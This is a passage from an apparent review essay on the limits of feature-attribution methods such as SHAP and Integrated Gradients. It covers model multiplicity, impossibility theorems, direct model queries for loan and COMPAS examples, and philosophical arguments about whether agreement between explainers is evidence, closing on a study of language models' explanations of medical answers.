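$$M \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\big)^2$$

For a 5% chance of error, the last factor is 2.71. If the difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For tumour perimeter and area, the difference is about 0.15 of the standard deviation, so the analyst needs about 120 models. If the true difference is zero, no number of models is enough to determine the order.

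The paper generally recommends at least 25 models. On simulated data with correlations of 0.9, this cut the flip rate from 19% to 4%. For tumour perimeter and area, the rate was still 30% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. That zero is probably an artefact. The researchers had only 50 models for this test, so every ensemble of 50 would have had the same members and given the same order. According to the formula, new ensembles of 50 would still get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

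A tie in DASH means that the models trained so far don't determine which feature ranks higher, and training more models may break it. Because DASH averages absolute values, its scores estimate how strongly a typical model from this training procedure relies on each feature, rather than explaining the averaged model. That estimate is useful for understanding the procedure.

### Reporting only what all good models agree on

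Laberge and colleagues go further than averaging and report only statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. For a given prediction, they first check that all the models put it on the same side of the baseline prediction. They then keep the features whose attributions have the same sign in every model $h$, and rank feature $i$ below feature $j$ only if every model does:

$$i \preceq j \iff |\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \;\text{ for all } h \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon)$$

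The result is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others open.

To show why this might be better than an average, they trained five neural networks on invented data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play the same role. Four networks gave $x_2$ more importance for the prediction they examined. The fifth, which was the second most accurate, gave $x_1$ more. The average attributions were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, a difference with no basis in the formula that generated the data. The partial order does not rank $x_1$ against $x_2$, but it ranks both above $x_3$, as all five networks did. It omits $x_4$, which had no effect on the outcome and whose attributions differed in sign across the networks.

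Five networks are a small sample of the possible good models. For some classes of model, Laberge and colleagues can check the whole set without sampling. Take a regression model with weights $\omega$ that adds up separate effects of each feature. Its attributions are weighted sums $a^\top\omega$, and the good models form an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights $\hat\omega$. The smallest and largest values of an attribution across the set are then

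$$a^\top\hat\omega \;\pm\; \sqrt{\epsilon - \hat{L}(\hat\omega)}\;\big\|A^{-1/2}a\big\|$$

where $A$ records how tightly the data constrain each combination of weights. If this range excludes zero, all the good models agree on the sign. Applying the same formula to the difference between two attributions shows whether the models agree on their order.

For the cheapest house, overall quality and first-floor area were the most important features in every good model. The lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price in the best-fitting model, but its effect did not have the same sign in all the good models, so the partial order left it out.

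Strongly correlated features can make the method nearly useless. In the income example, the good linear models include $2x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_1$, which disagree about the sign of both records. The partial order would drop both, although together they account for the entire prediction. Laberge and colleagues seem to have expected this problem, since they kept only one feature from each strongly correlated pair in the house data. Another solution is to report the two records as a group, since their signed attributions at (1, 1) add up to 1 in every model that predicts correctly. *The Attribution Impossibility* also recommends reporting group totals, but it uses absolute values, which would total 1 for A and 3 for $2x_1 - x_2$.

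A larger tolerance $\epsilon$ admits more models and leaves fewer statements on which they all agree. Laberge and colleagues plot this decline in agreed statements for the house data and choose a tolerance at a bend in the curve, so that a slight increase would not remove many statements. They also look for agreement within one class of model at a time. Given the low correlations between tree-based and linear models, a set that included both would probably support fewer statements.

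Every ordering in the partial order also appears in the average ranking, provided that the averaged models belong to the set. If every model gives $j$ a larger attribution than $i$, with consistent signs, so does their mean. The partial order is therefore a more cautious version of the average, and an analyst who uses it may say too little but will not contradict the average.

### The set and the deployed model

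All these methods suit questions about the data or the training procedure. A bank might want to know which characteristics of borrowers predict default, or whether retraining its model next month would change the reasons it gives applicants. A single model is a poor guide to either question. If an equally good model would have led to a different explanation, or even a different decision, the applicant also has grounds to ask why the bank chose the model it did.

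How the chosen model reached its decision is a separate question. American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Each time the lender retrains the model with a new seed, either feature may rank first, so the notice might cite insufficient income one time and excessive debt the next. The paper's solution is to run DASH with 25 models and tell the applicant that the two features are jointly the main risk factors.

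The even split in this example is illustrative. The paper's own tests gave mixed results. On simulated credit data where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order flipped 8% of the time. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. In another simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the top reason for refusal would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants.

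Even where the instability is real, the joint notice may be false. If the lender's model relies on income and ignores the debt ratio, debt played no part in the refusal, regardless of what 24 other models would have done. An applicant who paid off a loan because of the notice could be refused again with the same score. The paper acknowledges that its theorem applies to the Rashomon set and that a single fixed model can have a reproducible ranking. For debugging a deployed model, it recommends reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. That seems better advice for the notice too.

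Laberge and colleagues face the same limit in a study of COMPAS scores. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, whom COMPAS gave a risk score of 6, with a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences and a score of 3. Because they had no access to COMPAS, they trained their own models to predict its scores. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. In some models with a loss up to 2% higher, race contributed in the opposite direction, but age mattered most in all of them.

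They conclude that there are reasonable explanations of the difference that do not rely on the man being Black. They also warn against treating this as a fact about COMPAS, which uses 137 factors while their models used seven. The warning would still apply if they had used all 137, because showing that a good model could produce similar scores without counting race against the man does not show that COMPAS did.

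An attribution shared by every model in the set also holds for the deployed model if that model belongs to the set. But anyone with access to the deployed model could get the attribution from it directly, so the set adds only that other good models share it. Where attributions differ across the set, the other models can't show which one holds for the deployed model. Even one network may support several explanations, if different circuits seem to produce the same behaviour. To find out which income record its model uses, the bank can change one record, leave the other alone and see whether the prediction changes.

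## Fourth position: ask a defined question and test the model directly

Rerunning the model after changing one income record shows whether its output depends on that record. People who hold the fourth position want to answer most questions about models with this kind of direct test. The analyst first states what they want to know about the model's behaviour, such as whether a higher income would have lowered this applicant's predicted risk, and then runs the model on inputs that can answer the question. They consider attributions at best an indirect way to get the answer. The main argument for this view is a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about how little anyone can infer from a complete and linear attribution.

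### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a lender scores applicants on a single feature, savings, and a higher score is better. The baseline applicant has savings of 0 on some scale, and the current applicant has 1. Consider two models:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The first rises steadily. The second rises three times as fast, peaks at 1.5 and then falls. Both give the baseline applicant a score of 0 and the current applicant a score of 1.

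With only one feature, the SHAP value is the change in the prediction from the baseline, which is 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 1. The slope of $f$ is 1 throughout, so its average is 1. The slope of $g$ is 3 over the first half and −1 over the second, so its average is also $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 1$.

| Model | Score at 1 | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Score at 1.1 |
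|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

If the applicant asks whether saving a little more would help, the answer is yes under $f$ and no under $g$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree, returning 1 for both models, so an analyst who has only their output can't answer. Any other complete explainer would also return 1, because completeness determines the attribution when there is only one feature. The analyst can answer by running the model once more, at 1.1.

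### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by treating the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, say that the score falls as savings grow ($H_0$) or that it rises ($H_1$). A test $h$ takes the attribution and returns the probability with which the user answers "rises". Its quality depends on two numbers:

$$\text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f,x)) \qquad \text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f,x))\big]$$

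*Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise, and *specificity* is the same for all the models that fall. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. The theorem states that if the explainer is complete and linear, every test satisfies

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

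so no test is guaranteed to beat the person who guesses.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the hypotheses describe, and that the class of possible models contains functions made of several straight pieces, like $g$. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have identical attributions. For any number $a$ and any behaviour near the input, we can construct a one-feature function with that behaviour and then raise or lower it away from the input until its average over the baseline is exactly $a$ below its value at the input. In a model that adds up one-feature functions, a complete and linear explainer must give this feature an attribution of $a$. The two models use the same $a$ and the same functions for all other features, but this feature's function rises near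 the input in one model and falls in the other. Because their attributions are identical, the test returns the same probability $p$ for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. The models $f$ and $g$ are such a pair, with $a = 1$.

This is a worst-case result, and trained models may rarely look like $g$, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result and experiments on eight datasets. They drew ROC curves, which plot a test's rate of correct detections against its rate of false alarms. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing.

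*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) has since found something similar for the internal features of a neural network. It compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with the effects of changing those features directly. Closer agreement among the attribution methods did not mean closer agreement with the causal effects. Attributions for single inputs were better at indicating the direction of an effect, but averaging them removed this advantage.

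### A common misreading

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what users can infer from explainers that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The introduction to *The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. That paper's own theorem is a separate result about how correlated features are ranked across several models, whereas the problem with $f$ and $g$ arises with one feature and no retraining.

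Such properties can be incompatible, but it takes more than these two. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness, linearity and a rule called sensitivity are incompatible with a further rule, strong symmetry. Someone who accepted the misreading might choose an explainer that lacks one of the two properties and expect the problem to disappear. The theorem would not apply to that explainer, but this would not make the explainer informative.

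### Why averaging doesn't help

An analyst might hope that an ensemble of explainers would succeed where each one fails. Suppose every explainer in a method ensemble is complete and linear with the same baseline $\mu$, and take a weighted average with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\bar\phi_j = \sum_i w_i\,\phi^{(i)}_j$$

Adding this up over the features gives

$$\sum_j \bar\phi_j = \sum_i w_i \sum_j \phi^{(i)}_j = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(X)]\big) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(X)]$$

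so the average is complete. It is also linear. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, every explainer's number for feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, and so does their weighted average. The average is therefore one more complete and linear explainer, and the theorem applies to it.

In a model that adds up one-feature functions, the explainers all return the same list, so combining their lists with any weights that add up to 1 gives that list again. This holds even if an optimiser chooses new weights for each prediction, as Decker and colleagues do. However, the theorem does not cover some of the explainers in their ensembles, because those explainers are not complete.

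Mixing baselines doesn't solve the problem with the average either. If the weights are not negative, the result is complete with respect to a mixture of the baselines. For example, averaging attributions from baselines of 0 and 0.5 gives $f$ 0.75 and $g$ 0.25, which distinguishes these two models. But a third model that follows $f$ up to 0.5, climbs to 1.25 at 0.75, and falls back to 1 at the input also gets 0.75. For this model, more savings would again lower the score.

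The theorem does not apply to an average that includes the gradient, because such an average is not complete. Averaging the gradient with SHAP gives 1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$. This distinguishes the two models, but the 0 suggests that savings have no effect under $g$, whereas the gradient alone would have shown that savings lower the score.

### What the theorem leaves open

The gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$ because it measures the slope at the input, and the applicant's question was about a small change. How small the change must be depends on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope at the input is 1 and can't change by more than $\beta$ per unit of savings, the score is sure to keep rising until savings reach $1 + 1/\beta$. For an increase of 0.1, the analyst needs to know that $\beta$ is at most 10. Without such a limit, the score could start falling immediately after the input.

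*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* makes this precise for several kinds of explanation. Its definition starts with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. The explanation rules out some of these models. An explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there is some chance that the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and even about straight lines with tiny wiggles, where the gradient may reflect only the wiggle. They become informative once the user knows that slopes are bounded and can't change too fast.

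SHAP is also uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but it is informative about trees with a known maximum depth. It is uninformative about sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though it correctly reports each feature's contribution in those models. These negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. If a bank published the SHAP values of a thousand applicants, nobody could safely conclude anything new about the next applicant without some limit on the model's complexity.

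Restricting the class of models therefore changes what an attribution can show. If the lender guarantees that its model is a straight line, an attribution of 1 between savings of 0 and 1 means that the slope is 1. This rules out the model $g$, so the applicant knows that saving more will help. That conclusion depends heavily on the guarantee, which a lender omits if it publishes only the attribution.

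Attributions can also answer questions that match their definition. They correctly answer "How much higher is this score than the baseline score?" with 1 for both $f$ and $g$. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines a less obvious question, whether a model can do without a feature. Many scientists drop features whose average absolute SHAP value is close to zero. The paper shows that this can be a mistake even if the SHAP value is exactly zero for every possible case in the data. In its example, the data lie on a ring, and the function depends on the first feature everywhere on the ring. But SHAP also runs the function on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the function's values there can hide the dependence.

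Their remedy is to calculate SHAP values on every combination of values that the features can take individually, including the unusual ones. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero on all these combinations if and only if the function ignores the feature on all of them. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before running SHAP. If a feature's SHAP values on the shuffled data are small on average, removing the feature has little effect. They prove a similar result for KernelSHAP.

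A zero score for a single case guarantees much less. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two features in which the first feature's value alone guarantees the prediction, yet SHAP gives the first feature 0 and the second 1/2. The second feature's credit comes from cases where the first is unknown, but the first is known for this input. The paper recommends a logical definition instead, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

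### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on inputs chosen for the question at hand, and they prove that enough runs can answer the kind of question on which attributions fail. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that report their own attributions, overlooks this and describes Bilodeau and colleagues' results as only negative, without clear suggestions on where to go.

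The drawback is that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for a model with 10 features, which most banks could run in seconds. Exact SHAP would need about as many, since it covers 1,024 sets of features and even 20 baseline cases per set would take 20,480 queries. But a grid of three values per feature has 59,049 combinations for 10 features and about 3.5 billion for 20. An image has thousands of pixels, so its grid would be far larger.

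Narrower questions are much cheaper. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, study what refused loan applicants could do to get approved. They define a feature's *responsiveness* as the share of the possible changes to that feature that would turn the refusal into an approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = \text{approve} \;\big|\; x' \in R_j(x)\big)$$

$R_j(x)$ contains the inputs that the applicant could reach by changing feature $j$, together with any changes that must follow from it. For example, someone whose account history grows by five years is also five years older. Suppose an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because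 the applicant can't change it.

If a feature has too many possible values to try them all, Cheon and colleagues sample 500. Suppose 1% of the possible changes would lead to approval. The chance that all 500 samples miss them is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If no sample succeeds, the analyst can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of the possible changes to that feature alone would lead to approval.

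Cheon and colleagues used these scores to check the explanations that lenders commonly send to applicants, which list up to four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They trained a logistic regression on a dataset of 5,842 people with credit secured on their homes and looked at everyone it refused. In 77.3% of cases for SHAP and 92.7% for LIME, none of the four features could have changed the outcome on its own.

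These figures make the explainers look somewhat worse than they are. Only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have won approval by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% would have had to change two or more, and 22.2% could do nothing, so no list of single features could have helped either group. Among the 41.0%, SHAP named at least one useful feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, raises SHAP's figure to about 72%. That is still poor, because the lender can find the useful features by running its own model.

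Direct queries also found behaviour like that of the invented model $g$. An XGBoost model rejected one applicant who was using 99% of the available credit. It would have approved this person at 66% or at anything below 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get approved only by earning at least 581 less. A list that named income as a main factor would have misled this applicant into trying to earn more.

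### The limits of direct queries

An analyst who queries the model directly still has to make choices like those behind an explainer. Cheon and colleagues decide which changes are possible and weight them equally. Their basic rules exclude only what is clearly impossible, so the scores are upper limits on what a real applicant could achieve. A responsiveness of 2/3 also doesn't tell the applicant which changes to make, and the scores cover one feature at a time, so they miss the 36.8% who need to change several. Direct querying does make these choices easier to see and dispute than a baseline hidden in a program's default settings.

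An accurate answer to one question can also be wrong for another. In another example from Cheon and colleagues, a model approves people under 60 who have enough savings and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. An older applicant with good savings can't change the outcome, so every responsiveness score is 0. Cheon and colleagues would send the applicant no list of features and would alert the developers or regulators. That avoids false hope, but the model refused the applicant because of age, and the applicant may have a legal interest in knowing that. Testing whether the model approves the same applicant with a lower age and unchanged savings would reveal the reason.

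Someone also has to think of the question first. A data scientist who doesn't suspect that a model relies on the word "Posting" has no reason to delete that word and rerun the model. "When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?" accepts that attributions can be useful for exploring data and debugging, where a wrong hint does little harm. An analyst can use them to find suspicious features and then query the model to test those features.

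### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further, arguing that in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields, people should mostly avoid models that need a separate explanation. If the lender published the formula for $g$, anyone could see, without using SHAP or querying the model, that more savings lower the score above 0.5.

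Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". A completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Even an explanation that nearly always matches the model's predictions may rely on different features. Rudin gives the example of an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may instead have relied on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

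Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate on data with meaningful features, such as records of loans or arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, because it helped the team find faults in the data.

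The third position gives Rudin's argument some extra support. If many models predict about equally well, a bank has less excuse for choosing one that nobody can interpret.

However, the claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim about the model, such as that this applicant's score would fall if savings rose by 0.1, can be entirely correct without reproducing the model. Direct queries produce claims of this kind.

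*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that in a sufficiently complex environment, no system that performs well enough for practical use can have an explanation that is both fully faithful and short enough for people to understand. A readable model is its own faithful explanation, so it could not perform well enough in such an environment. The paper concludes that people should often give up complete faithfulness, whereas Rudin would give up the opaque model. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from structured data with a modest number of meaningful features. For photographs, Rudin argues only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. *Sum-of-Parts* attempts this with a network that learns groups of features during training and attributes its predictions to them.

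Some questions about a readable model are also hard to answer. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reviews proofs that, even for a decision tree, it is computationally hard to determine whether some small set of features is enough to make a prediction very likely. These are worst-case results about large trees, so they don't prevent anyone from reading three rules, but they do matter for a bank that replaces a neural network with a tree of several thousand branches and calls it transparent.

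Rudin considers commercial interest the hardest obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could apply three published rules themselves, and Rudin sees policy as the only solution. A company can allow direct queries without publishing its model, but researchers still need permission to run it, which Laberge and colleagues didn't have for COMPAS.

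## Does agreement show that an explanation is right?

Suppose three explainers estimate a feature's contribution at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the true contribution is 0.7, their mean is exactly right. If it is 0.2, the mean's squared error is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.16 for the explainer that returned 0.6. The spread of the estimates is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal *shared bias*, an error that all or most members of an ensemble make in the same direction.

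An analyst who treated the numbers as independent measurements would report a contribution of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.06. If the true contribution is 0.2, that estimate is off by more than eight standard errors. People do reason this way, as in the heart failure study, which treated a match between SHAP and LIME as strong evidence about the core predictors. The strength of such evidence depends on how independent the explainers' errors are.

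### Averaging when errors are correlated

Suppose an analyst runs $M$ explainers on many predictions. Each explainer's error varies between predictions with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two explainers have correlation $r$. To find the variance of the mean's error, add up the $M$ variances and the $M(M-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$, and divide by $M^2$:

$$\frac{Ms^2 + M(M-1)\,rs^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)r\right)$$

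If the errors are independent, $r$ is 0 and ten explainers reduce the variance to a tenth. If $r$ is 0.5, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.45, so 55% of the variance remains. Ten explainers with this correlation therefore reduce the variance less than two independent ones would. A hundred would still leave 50.5%, and adding more never brings it below 50%. A constant bias $b$ shared by all the explainers adds $b^2$ to the expected squared error, however many the analyst runs.

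Correlated errors also make the explainers look more reliable than they are by bringing their results closer together. The expected variance between explainers is $s^2(1-r)$. With ten explainers and $r = 0.5$, an analyst who assumed independence would estimate the variance of the mean at $0.05s^2$, but the true variance is $0.55s^2$, eleven times as large.

Rieger and Hansen motivate their method by noting that ensembles can reduce bias as well as variance. Averaging reduces bias when the members' biases point in different directions, as when one explainer overstates the importance of debt and another understates it. A bias that all the members share remains in the mean in full.

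### Why explainers make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured $r$ for explainers in general, because that would require knowing the true explanations. But there are good reasons to expect it to be well above zero.

Many explainers use the same gradients. All five members of Rieger and Hansen's ensemble pass signals backwards through the network, so a misleading gradient can affect all of them. Rieger and Hansen also cite a 2019 study by Heo and colleagues, in which an attacker alters the network's weights to change its explanations while barely changing its outputs. The attacks carried over to every explainer considered. So a bank could, in principle, build a model for which several explainers agree on a harmless-looking feature.

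Explainers can also agree because they share a baseline. Suppose the loan applicant has no savings, and the model counts this heavily against people. If the baseline sets every feature to zero, then gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all attribute zero to savings, because the applicant's savings equal the baseline's. Each attribution is correct for that comparison, but the applicant would be wrong to conclude that savings played no part in the refusal. Schlegel and Hänsch describe the same problem in images, where regions that match the baseline can get low scores even when they are important.

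LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion can also share errors because all three run the model on altered inputs. According to Schlegel and Hänsch, Bluecher and colleagues argue that pictures with missing parts fall outside the network's training data. A change in the prediction may then show only how the network reacts to such pictures, and that reaction can affect all three explanations.

The agreement that Krishna and colleagues found fits this account. The pairs that agreed strongly included LIME with KernelSHAP, which both switch regions of a picture on and off, and the gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. The explainers that agree most are often those that work most similarly, so their agreement is the least informative. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly on the models $f$ and $g$ but didn't distinguish one model from the other. Explainers that hardly respond to a network's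 weights could also agree whatever the network had learned.

### The case for agreement

Scientists regularly rely on agreement, often with good reason. Philosophers of science call a result *robust* if several different methods lead to it. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* mentions the physicist Jean Perrin, who used thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, to argue that atoms exist. The methods gave about the same value, which would be a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist.

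Schupbach also reports a calculation by the philosopher William Wimsatt. If each of $n$ methods misleads us with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all of them mislead us with probability $p^n$. Four such methods that each fail 20% of the time would all fail at once 0.16% of the time.

An older result makes a similar case for majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often as the group grows. For example, suppose the question is whether the bank's model relies on debt, and each explainer gives the right answer 70% of the time. With three explainers, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with eleven, 92%. But if each explainer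 is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time.

The independence assumption is a problem even for real juries. Dietrich and List, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, point out that jurors can judge a defendant's guilt only from the evidence in the courtroom. If that evidence points to the wrong person, adding careful jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely. If the evidence is misleading in 20% of trials, even a huge jury that always reads it correctly will be wrong in 20% of trials. Similarly, explainers that all work from the same gradients can agree on a wrong explanation when those gradients are misleading.

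Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Rieger and Hansen's experiment seems to show this tension too. LIME was the only method they tested that doesn't use gradients, so it was the most promising source of independent errors, but they left it out of the average. It also had the lowest score of the six methods on three of the five classifiers. Including it would have made the ensemble more diverse but lowered the average quality of its members.

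In another chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that one option is objectively correct. This holds for the question "Does the prediction change if debt falls by $10,000 and nothing else changes?", but it doesn't hold for "Is debt the most important feature?" until someone chooses a definition of importance.

### Ruling out rival explanations

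Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. The motion could have come from something peculiar to that plant, so Brown tried other pollens, which also moved. It could have come from a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, and these moved too. Perrin later cited the experiments as evidence that the motion comes from unseen movements in the liquid.

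Brown's experiments were far from independent, since many differed only in what was floating in the water. On Schupbach's account, they were convincing because each one eliminated a rival explanation. A new test adds support if the favoured hypothesis predicts the same result as before and a surviving rival predicts a different one.

The bank's analyst can apply this rule if Integrated Gradients attributes most of the applicant's risk to debt. The model may rely heavily on debt, or the result may come from an odd baseline. Running SHAP with the same baseline does little to separate these hypotheses, since debt should rank first again under both. Running Integrated Gradients with several other baselines separates them much better, so changing one explainer's settings can be more informative than adding a second explainer.

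Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it often fails for theoretical models. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a certain measure will end it. The measure's real effect explains these predictions only if the models are good enough to detect whether the measure would work. Their agreement could therefore support, at most, the combined claim that the measure works and the models can detect this.

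The same gap exists between attributions and the model they explain. If three explainers all rank debt first, the model's reliance on debt can explain their agreement only if they can detect that reliance. Their agreement doesn't show that they can, so this needs separate evidence.

### Objections to arguments from agreement

The population biologist Richard Levins made a famous argument of this kind in 1966. He suggested that biologists compare several simplified models and trust the results on which they agree, because truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober (1993) rejected this in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. According to Schupbach, they pointed out that Levins's models all share a core biological assumption and so can't be independent, and they objected that comparing models with one another is a nonempirical way to confirm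 anything.

The objection about empirical evidence applies more to model ensembles than to method ensembles. An explainer runs the bank's model, so its output is at least data about that model. Finding that debt matters in 25 other models provides no data about the one that refused the loan.

Philosophers still disagree about how much independence is necessary. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that theoretical models can't have the kind of independence that a leading defence of Levins relies on. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* calls this criticism cogent but replies that agreement can raise confidence somewhat without independence. High confidence, however, requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Similarly, in the variance formula with $r = 0.5$, a second explainer removes 25% of the variance, and the next eight together remove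 only another 20%.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, work out when two pieces of evidence are sure to be stronger than one. The pieces must be independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Each piece then multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance if it is false. The methods may share background assumptions only if these are very well established.

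They also show that without this condition, two pieces of evidence can be weaker together than one alone, even if the two rely on different materials or theories. To illustrate with invented figures for the bank, suppose an explainer ranks debt first 70% of the time if the model mainly relies on debt, and 40% of the time if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Chance if the model relies on debt | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
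|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer ranks debt first | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 64% |
| Two do, with independent errors | 49% | 16% | 3.06 | 75% |
| Two do, but they always make this mistake together | 49% | 40% | 1.23 | 55% |

In the last row, two explainers citing debt is weaker evidence that debt matters than one explainer citing it. If debt matters, both cite it only about half the time, because each sometimes misses it. If debt doesn't matter, the artefact that leads one explainer to cite it also leads the other to, so their agreement is partly due to the artefact.

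Biologists once made this kind of mistake on a large scale. Stegenga and Menon describe the *mesosome*, a structure that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed they had discovered inside bacteria. It appeared under electron and light microscopes, with several ways of preserving the cells, and apparently even in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes and spent years trying to find out what they did. Most scientists now think that mesosomes were artefacts. They changed their minds partly because of new methods of fixing bacteria, and Schupbach notes that mesosomes appeared with some methods of preparation and not with others. Changing the microscope did not test whether the preparation was creating the mesosomes.

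The mesosome case also involved selective counting. Stegenga and Menon mention that some of the evidence seemed to conflict from the start. They add that a historian of the episode thinks researchers explained the conflict away by pointing to differences in experimental setup. Analysts who run many explainers may be tempted to do the same. If six explainers each picked a top feature at random from the seven in the COMPAS data, there would be a 96% chance that at least two picked the same one and a 29% chance that at least three did. An analyst who reported only the matching explanations could nearly always claim some agreement.

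Agreement is good evidence only under fairly demanding conditions. The explanations must support the same claim about the same model, and each must be more likely to support it when it is true than when it is false. They must also be unlikely to share an error, and the analyst must count the explanations that disagreed. For the claim that debt raised the applicant's score, lowering the debt and rerunning the model is a better check than another attribution, because it uses neither gradients nor a zero baseline.

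### Agreement among language models

Language models can explain their answers in words, and people may take it as a good sign when a model repeats an answer or several models agree. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested both signs on medical questions. They gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma, 150 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam, and asked each question ten times to see how consistent the answers were.

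To test the explanations, the researchers had each model name five clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time from the question and asked again, counting the concept as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this test, or about 1.2 out of five.

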